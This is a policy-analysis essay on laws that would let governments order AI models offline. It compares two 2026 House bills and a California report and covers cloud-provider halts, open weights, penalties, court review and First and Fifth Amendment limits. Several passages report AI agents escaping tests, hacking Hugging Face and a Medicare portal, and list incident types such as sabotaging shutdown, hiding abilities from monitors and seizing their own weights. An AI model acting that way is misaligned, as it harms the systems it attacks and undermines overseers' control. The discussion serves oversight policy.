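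Providers' financial interests are another reason not to rely on requests. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google. A provider that owns part of a developer would lose money by cutting it off, while one that sells competing models might agree to do so too readily. Such ties don't always decide what a company does, since Amazon told officials about the weakness in Fable 5 despite having invested heavily in Anthropic. But Amazon also develops its own models, so an outsider could suspect it of protecting its investment or of trying to hurt a competitor.

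A regulator could also halt a deployment through the cloud provider when the developer depends on it. Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a developer that loses its provider can't easily find a replacement. The social network Parler needed far less computing, but it was still offline for about five weeks after Amazon suspended its hosting in January 2021.

Ordering the cloud provider to carry out a halt loses this advantage when the developer owns the data centre. Heim and colleagues argue that rules for cloud providers should apply to such companies too, so that they can't avoid checks by calling their computing internal. The companies would then still have to keep records, but an order to the provider would go to the same company that had just refused to stop.

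Other developers spread a model over several clouds. As the earlier calculation with three hosts showed, the chance of a complete halt falls as more companies have to comply. Each provider sees only its own share of the computing, so Heim and colleagues want providers to submit reports in a standard form that regulators can use to combine them. A model may also run in several countries. The American government can usually give orders to an American cloud company about its foreign data centres, though local law may conflict with them. Other governments lack this power over the largest providers outside their own territory.

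### Copies that neither route reaches

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither it nor its cloud provider can recall them. Officials could have popular download sites remove the files and cloud companies stop offering the model. That would reduce casual use, since the largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would keep them. Maldonado concludes that intervention should come before publication, as should any required safety tests. A developer could also offer the model only as a hosted service for its first few months, so that a halt would still work if a serious fault appeared during that time.

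The risk of theft is another reason to act before release. Heim and colleagues judged that providers' ordinary security, combined with good precautions by the developer, could probably stop opportunistic thieves but not well-resourced, persistent ones. Once a thief has the weights, an order to the developer can't halt the stolen copy. A provider might unknowingly host that copy, because it can't normally see which model a customer is running. The weights therefore need strong protection as soon as training produces them, which may be months before the public hears of the model.

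A model that could copy itself to outside computers would create a similar problem to a stolen one. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and two colleagues proposed that before certain AI products can be used in Britain, they must be shown to be incapable of evading shutdown or replicating themselves in ways that endanger computer systems. The AI Security Institute would have to approve each product, which would amount to licensing, a much heavier form of regulation than a power to halt. The requirement would also be hard to satisfy, because tests can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, though they can reveal one it has.

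Contracts can cover copies that business partners hold with the developer's permission, but other outside copies are harder to reach. According to the California report, as Al Bayan describes it, models already deployed on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

Governments have only partial control over foreign developers' models, even before release. A government can make approval a condition of offering a model in its own market, forbid domestic cloud companies to host it and restrict access to foreign services. But it can't make a developer with no presence in the country withdraw the model elsewhere. Maldonado suggests sanctions or remedies under international law, but both are slower than closing a gateway, which takes a few minutes.

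She also concludes from these limits that before officials restrict an American hosted model, they should show that the dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models. Otherwise, she argues, the halt adds no security and drives users to products that no American authority can switch off. This is a reasonable test when the worry is what people might learn from a model, although a free and easy service can still give an ability to many more people than a download that takes skill to run. The test makes little sense when the danger is the model's own conduct, since an equally capable model abroad is no reason to leave an agent running while it breaks into hospitals' computers.

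## Writing a legal power to order a halt

A law that lets officials halt a deployment must specify which developers it covers, what must happen before officials can act, how sure they must be, what they may order, and how the order ends. Three American texts from 2026 make these choices differently. Two are U.S. House bills from 23 July: the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The third is California's November report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with the emergency services office and outside experts.

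California's legislature had already passed a narrower bill in 2024, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he accepted the need for safety rules but said they should rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how he changed his mind in September 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped from tests, and asked for advice on requiring a kill switch. SB 1047 was mainly about whether a developer could stop its model, while the 2026 texts would also let an official require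 the developer to stop it.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control |
| Proof | The Secretary's determination | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Compelling evidence |
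| Measures | Proportionate to the incident | Any limit on development, deployment or internal use | The least restrictive that will work |
| Access to a court | Within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order | While the order is in force |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison | For the legislature to set |
| End of the order | No date | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | When the danger has passed |

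### Which developers the power covers

Under the Kill Switch Act, an AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company counts as a "covered entity" if it operates such technology, offers it to others (for example, as a hosted service), and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

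These tests leave gaps. Suppose a new developer releases its first model in March and earns $2 billion from it by December. The government could not use the power against it that year, because the developer had no revenue the year before. A model whose computing would cost $110 million today would fall below the threshold if cloud prices dropped by 10%, although it would be no less dangerous. The Secretary of Homeland Security must update both definitions by rule every year and could close these gaps, but the same official could also widen the power considerably without another vote in Congress.

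The FRONTIER Act instead uses a computing threshold. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill reserves duties such as audits for developers with large revenues and budgets, but its emergency power has no revenue test, so it reaches a laboratory that has never sold anything. That makes sense, because sales are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A revenue test is better suited to standing duties that cost money every year. One weakness of the bill is that officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below it if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

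A FRONTIER Act order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it, which could include a cloud provider that knowingly keeps a suspended model running. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't comply by suspending one version and releasing a slightly retrained copy under a new name. The Kill Switch Act has no such provisions, although a large deployer that builds its product on someone else's model might itself meet the bill's tests.

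### Acting after an incident or before one

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order under the Kill Switch Act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
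- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires that someone has already been harmed. Officials could therefore act quite early against a model that resists control, but they might have to wait for deaths or heavy losses if the danger came from people misusing a model that follows instructions.

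The bill would probably not have given Homeland Security the power to order Claude Fable 5 offline in June, although its sponsors present it as a remedy for that dispute. In a press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they say the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law". Researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, but as far as is publicly known, the model had not killed anyone, caused $100 million in damage, resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in guidance on the tools that developers may have to build. Officials could require a developer to have those tools but could not order it to use them until an incident occurred.

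The FRONTIER Act's trigger is a finding by the Secretary of Commerce that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

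That would have given officials a basis for acting against Fable 5, but they would have had to show that the weakness could lead to a disaster on this scale. Anthropic would have pointed to its tests in which eight other models reproduced the most worrying result. It is unclear whether the bill allows this defence. The bill covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic if anyone could use the other models. But it excludes information the public can get elsewhere only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model, which counts against Anthropic. Legislators should settle this point, since developers will probably raise it in every dispute about misuse.

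California's proposal would also let officials act before any harm occurs if there is an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model, according to UA.News. State law already defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters.

An incident trigger, which allows a halt only after a model has caused harm, may come too late, while a risk trigger, which allows a halt before then, invites mistakes. An example with invented numbers shows when each is preferable. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings about models over several years, and five are genuine. Under a risk trigger, officials halt four of the five dangerous models in time, but also halt 10 harmless ones by mistake. The fifth dangerous model causes an attack, and they then halt it too. Each halt costs the public $2 billion in lost services, so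 the 15 halts cost $30 billion. Under an incident trigger, officials halt only the five dangerous models, at a cost of $10 billion, but each causes an attack first. The risk trigger therefore prevents four attacks for an extra $20 billion, which makes it preferable if the average attack would cost the public more than $5 billion.

If each attack costs $50 billion, total losses are $80 billion under the risk trigger and $260 billion under the incident trigger. If each attack costs only $3 billion, the risk trigger is worse, at $33 billion against $25 billion. The two break even at $5 billion an attack. This supports combining a risk trigger with a high threshold for harm, as the FRONTIER Act does. It makes sense to act earlier when milder measures are available. If officials could usually restrict one function at a cost of $500 million instead of halting the whole model, the break-even point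 would fall to $1.25 billion an attack.

A statute can also use both triggers. Officials could act on imminent risk when the possible harm is catastrophic, and wait for an incident when the harm is smaller. Resistance to shutdown should be grounds for a halt under either trigger, because it is evidence that a later order might not work.

### The Hugging Face breach under the Kill Switch Act

Lieu's office also says the bill would deal with the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that the bill covers that attack.

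OpenAI would be a covered entity, since it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500 million a year. But the bill defines a covered entity as one that offers "such technology" to others and earns money from it, and a lawyer could argue that "such technology" means the particular system that caused the incident. A model that OpenAI had used only internally would then fall outside the bill, because nobody else had access to it and it had earned nothing. The better reading may be that OpenAI's public products make it a covered entity and that the power then extends to all its large models, but the text is ambiguous.

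The larger obstacle is that the bill counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, so OpenAI could say that the exclusion applied. Officials would reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs. But the company could rely instead on "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

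Officials would then have to fit the attack into one of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died, and the estimated $4 million to $15 million in computing for the investigation is far below the $100 million threshold. The best fit is the loss-of-control scenario, which depends on the system's goal. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well in a hacking test. If they attacked a real company to do well, they were arguably pursuing the goal OpenAI intended, though by means it had not allowed. The same problem arises with the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal while doing research OpenAI had requested on medicine spending. That agent wasn't being tested, so the exclusion would not apply, but it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it.

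A court might reject all of these arguments. Officials would still have to deal with them during an emergency, and a developer that wanted to keep its systems running would have a respectable case for refusing.

Excluding testing makes sense because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in order to study it, and they would have less reason to test if every successful test counted as an incident. A narrower exclusion could protect that work by covering only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and affects nobody outside. The definition of loss of control could refer to unauthorised actions as well as unintended goals.

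The FRONTIER Act's emergency power avoids both problems, because it covers development and internal use and has no general exclusion for testing. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers it names. But officials would have had to show that the agents could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The attack on Hugging Face probably did much less harm than that, so they would have had to base their case on what the agents might do next.

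An order also depends on how soon officials hear of an incident. The Kill Switch Act gives a developer 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. California's report recommends cutting the state's 15-day deadline for critical incidents to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The FRONTIER Act would also require licensed outside auditors to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers.

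### How much proof officials need

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then "determine" that an incident has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof. This would be more worrying if the trigger were a risk rather than an incident, since evidence about a past event is usually firmer than a prediction. But an incident can also be hard to establish because, for example, a system that has concealed its intentions may look the same from outside as one that has made an ordinary mistake.

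The FRONTIER Act requires more proof as time passes. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", but a final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic complained in June that it had received the government's evidence only verbally. Under the Act, requesting a hearing would have entitled it to the information behind the order.

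The bill also requires a technical assessment for a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for judging the danger. A Secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by publishing no methods. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publication, and developers would also know in advance which tests they need to pass.

According to UA.News' summary, California's report would require "compelling evidence" from the start. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts messages from criminals who claim to have used a model to plan an attack on water systems, and government testers have reproduced about half of their method. A state court might well find that this evidence is not compelling. The Secretary of Commerce could probably issue a provisional order and use the following weeks to complete the tests. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could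 not act until the criminals' use of the model led to a listed incident, however strong the evidence became.

A low standard of evidence is reasonable at the start of a halt, because a developer can quickly restore a hosted model. The standard should rise as the halt continues, since each further week offline does more harm to users and gives officials more time to investigate.

### What officials may order

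All three texts allow measures milder than a full shutdown. The Kill Switch Act requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and it names actions ranging from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The bill does not mention training. An order to stop producing answers seems to cover copies the developer uses internally, but Congress could remove any doubt by stating this in the bill.

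The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development as well as deployment and internal use. An order could apply to certain people, purposes or means of access, and could depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. In June, the export-control letter could restrict access only by nationality. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have barred Fable 5 from answering questions about software flaws until Anthropic installed a better classifier, and left the rest of the service running.

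California's proposal would protect developers more than a proportionality test does, because it would require the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat. Suppose officials could stop an attack either by suspending a model or by disabling its web browsing. If the attack is serious enough, both measures may be proportionate, but only disabling web browsing is the least restrictive. The stricter test protects users from needless disruption. But it also lets a developer's lawyers spend weeks devising a milder measure and then argue in court that it would have been enough, even though officials had only hours to decide. A statute could address this by requiring courts to judge officials on what they reasonably knew when they gave the order.

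### How quickly an order takes effect

A FRONTIER Act order takes effect when officials deliver it to the developer, and must include a timeline for compliance. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close to allow it, but must explain why in writing and let the developer fix the problem promptly afterwards. This sequence resembles the one Massachusetts proposed for taxes in 1788, but adds an emergency exception.

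The Kill Switch Act requires no notice and sets no deadline. Follow-up duties, such as notifying users, would only have to be completed "as soon as practicable". Officials would have to put a deadline in each order. That is probably workable, but a statute could set a default, such as two hours for a hosted model, in case a hurried official omits one.

California's order would be binding immediately, but the state would use it only if a company had failed or refused to contain the danger itself. This lets the developer, which knows its systems better than the state does, act first. It could also cause delay if a company says it is working on the problem and officials can't tell whether it is. Giving the company a fixed number of hours to respond would make clear when the state may step in.

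### What disobedience costs

The Kill Switch Act sets a maximum civil penalty of $20 million for each day that a company violates an emergency order, and $2 million a day for breaking the act's other rules, such as the duty to be able to shut a system down. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this figure, which works out to about $192 million a day. The $20 million penalty would be roughly 10% of that daily amount.

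A halt would not normally cost a developer all its revenue, so it is fairer to compare the penalty with what the suspended model earns. If one model brought in half of the reported $70 billion, it would earn about $96 million a day. The company could pay the $20 million daily fine and still keep $76 million, less the cost of running the model. A model would have to earn at least $7.3 billion a year to cover the fine. For a developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue test, the penalty would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. A fixed penalty therefore takes the smallest share of revenue from the companies whose models are likely to have the most users. A penalty set as a share of turnover, like the EU's, would avoid this.

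The fine would also come late, because the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to be heard. The Secretary must also consider any good-faith efforts to comply. An executive who believes the order is mistaken may expect the government to settle for much less than the maximum.

The power to go to court matters more than the fine because, if a company ignores an injunction, fines for contempt can keep rising until defiance costs more than the model earns. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief". That presumably includes an injunction, but the bill doesn't say so, and the government might have to meet the usual tests for one, such as showing irreparable harm. The case would also have to pass from one department to another before it reached a judge.

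The FRONTIER Act has a lower daily penalty of $10 million but much stronger enforcement. If the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or similar order, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs others to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Executives who could treat a corporate fine as a business expense would probably take these personal penalties more seriously.

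A clause near the end of the Kill Switch Act could weaken its enforcement further. If a "technical defect" causes a violation, the violation doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause seems meant for minor failures to maintain the required tools, but it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If a faulty shutdown left copies of a dangerous model running in one data centre, the developer could claim to have 30 days to fix the defect. Congress should exempt emergency orders from this clause.

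### Who reviews an order

Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, after which an unanswered request counts as denied, so the developer will know the result within a week of receiving the order. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The bill does not appear to require the developer to wait for the Secretary's decision first, and it sets no deadline for the court to rule.

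A week is quick for an administrative appeal, but the official who gave the order also decides the appeal. The petition is therefore most useful for correcting plain mistakes, such as an order that names the wrong version of a model. A developer that disputes the government's judgement will want to challenge the order in court.

The FRONTIER Act gives developers a fuller hearing but makes them wait much longer for a judge. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing before an officer whom the Secretary may appoint, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Until a final order replaces the provisional one, which could take up to 45 days, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If it lapses without a final order, the bill seems to leave no way to challenge it on other grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so an equally long halt could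 begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

If a developer disobeyed a provisional order, the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce it, and the judge would have to do so without considering whether the order was sound. Once there was a final order, the federal district court in Washington would have to hear any challenge as fast as possible, and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

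California's report would let a developer ask a court for a temporary injunction while the order stays in force. This is the quickest of the three routes to a judge, and officials who know a judge will see the evidence early have a reason to prepare their case properly. The danger is that a judge with little time and no technical staff may lift a justified order. A statute could reduce that danger by giving the court a neutral technical adviser and a deadline of a few days.

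### How an order ends

An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. The Act also requires no test for the model's return and gives the developer no right to a new decision once it has repaired the fault. A developer that fixed the problem on the tenth day would be past the 48-hour deadline for a petition, so it would have to persuade the Secretary informally or hope that a court would treat the repair as relevant. Anthropic was in much the same position in June, when it had to negotiate its models' return without knowing the standard they had to meet.

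Under the FRONTIER Act, every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if a repair could remove the danger, describe the repair. The Secretary must withdraw the order, or part of it, once those conditions are met or the danger has gone. A developer can apply for withdrawal at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

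These deadlines keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent by neglect, but they could also end a halt that is still needed. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order for the same activity unless the facts have changed materially. An official who missed the deadline by a day could therefore lose the power to keep a model offline, even if it was as dangerous as before. Letting a court grant one short extension would solve this.

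California would require officials to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate each case and update its safety guidance. Neither federal bill requires such a review, although both require reports to Congress. California's reviews would be valuable because the field has so few precedents, particularly if the state published the results.

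### Objections to the proposals

One common objection is that a kill switch creates false confidence. Newsom made a version of this objection in his 2024 veto message, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The 2026 bills are open to the same criticism. An order can't recall published weights, and the Kill Switch Act's name suggests a more dependable shutdown mechanism than its text requires. The Act requires developers to maintain the ability to shut a system down but doesn't expressly require them to test it. California's report is stronger on this point because developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

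The bill's supporters don't claim it solves everything. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, quoted by Lieu's office, says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. That answers the objection fairly well, as long as officials don't treat the power as a substitute for safety testing before release.

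Critics also say that such powers would slow innovation. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust developers who can control their agents. This is plausible as a reason to make developers build shutdown tools, which a hospital might value. It is less convincing as a reason to let the government order a halt, because a hospital that relies on a model gains little from knowing that an official can switch it off, unless it trusts the official to do so rarely and for good reason. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a requirement, but that requirement also concerned companies' ability to shut systems down, not the government's power to order it.

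The third objection is that officials will misuse the power, for instance to punish a company they dislike. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the June dispute showed the existing arrangement is already open to politics and to unverified claims from companies, since Amazon's report about a competitor's model led to a worldwide outage within two days. He proposes a specialised agency with emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. It is fair to compare this proposal with the existing arrangement, because officials have already used export controls to stop a model, and Congress can't return to a world in which they have no means of doing so.

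For the same reason, a new power reduces misuse only if it replaces the improvised ones. The Kill Switch Act would leave them all in place, so an official who couldn't meet its conditions could use export controls instead. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would make any other such action unenforceable and let the developer sue. An official could still get around this by giving a different reason, such as the risk of a foreign military obtaining the technology.

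### Where the proposals stand

None of the three proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. If they expire, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, is to co-chair a new House group on AI safety with two Democrats.

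The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for legislation, but President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted for a bill, it would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could attract veto-proof majorities, though he is less sure of this than of support for stricter export controls. He also suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass.

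California may act sooner. Its report has no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. According to CalMatters, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

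## Keeping the power lawful and hard to abuse

A government that can switch off a model can also threaten to do so because the developer has criticised the president, or because officials dislike the model's answers about politics. If the government carried out the threat, the developer would lose money immediately, while a court might take months to rule that officials had acted unlawfully. Other developers would see this and take more care not to offend officials. Even people who think AI models are very dangerous can object to direct authority for this reason.

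### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

One federal judge has found that American officials unlawfully punished an AI developer by using a national security power against it. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

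Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which came after both announcements. Its main claim was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to the copies the military runs, and the government produced no evidence that it does.

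Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them in public.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, explains that the statute in Lin's case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the second covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate one. The majority held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).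 The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

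The dispute shows how much a statute's wording matters, though it is not a precedent for a halt because neither designation stopped the public from using Claude. Officials lost under a law aimed at sabotage but won, on much the same facts, under a law with broader terms. Congress should therefore define the trigger for a halt narrowly enough that officials can't apply it to a contract dispute.

### When a halt restricts speech

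The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart's test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

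A halt raises a First Amendment problem only if the model or its output counts as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training code, because engineers write it and discuss it with each other, but probably not weights, which nobody reads and which serve as instructions to a machine. They expect courts to protect a model's outputs as the speech of the person using it, but not to give the model any rights of its own.

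The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether source code or a chatbot's outputs are speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export his encryption program, and judges agreed that his source code was speech. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) treats the case as the benchmark. But Mark and Scher point out that the ruling binds no other court, and the appeals court withdrew its opinion before the dispute ended. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's outputs were speech.

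Even if outputs are speech, officials may be able to restrict them. If an order targets particular content, courts apply strict scrutiny, so the order must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If the order has nothing to do with content, the government needs only an important interest and a reasonable fit. An order suspending a model because its agents keep breaking into computers is about conduct, so the easier test probably applies. If officials instead leave the model running but forbid it to answer questions about modifying viruses, they are restricting a topic and may face strict scrutiny. The milder measure could be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher think the government could still win such a case, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let it forbid even peaceful training for terrorist groups.

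Two Supreme Court cases suggest that a halt aimed at dangerous conduct would survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop because prostitution was taking place there, although the closure also stopped the sale of books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. However, Congress passed that law after long debate, whereas an official would issue a halt order within hours.

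When a law requires a licence before speech, courts demand clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden of proof that falls on the government. Mark and Scher apply these requirements to the approval of models before release. Whether they also apply to a halt is untested, because a halt comes after release, but a statute that met them would be easier to defend. Settled law bars officials from punishing a developer for publicly criticizing them, but in practice the developer has to prove that the criticism was the reason for the punishment.

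### Notice, hearings and emergencies

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Due process normally means telling a company what officials intend to do and why, and letting it answer before they act. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for haste.

Officials can act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Lin explains that the government may also freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, since the group could otherwise move it. But she held that officials must show a specific reason for urgency and can't rely on "national security" in general. The appeals court in Washington took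 the same approach in August 2026, when it ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label the sensor maker Hesai a Chinese military company.

Officials could therefore probably halt a model immediately and without notice if criminals were using it, as long as the developer got a hearing soon afterwards. They would struggle to justify skipping notice for a fault they had known about for a month. Fable 5 is a harder case because the government never published evidence showing how urgent the danger was.

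Courts disagree about what should happen when officials skip notice without good reason. Lin thought the lack of notice mattered a great deal, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's false belief that the company could switch off deployed copies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit majority found the Pentagon's procedural failures harmless because hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that reasoning stands, an official who has already decided to act has little reason to hear from the developer first.

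### The need for authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute authorised the seizure. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

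Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people use might well fall under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Rinehart found no clear provision for pausing AI in the Defense Production Act or in the president's emergency powers, and Mark and Scher conclude that their licensing scheme would need new legislation. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The government would probably use that argument to defend export controls on a model, though no court has decided whether it would succeed.

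A halt statute would settle whether a regulator has the authority to stop a deployment, but it would leave constitutional questions open because Congress can't authorise an agency to violate the First or Fifth Amendment.

### Informal power without a statute

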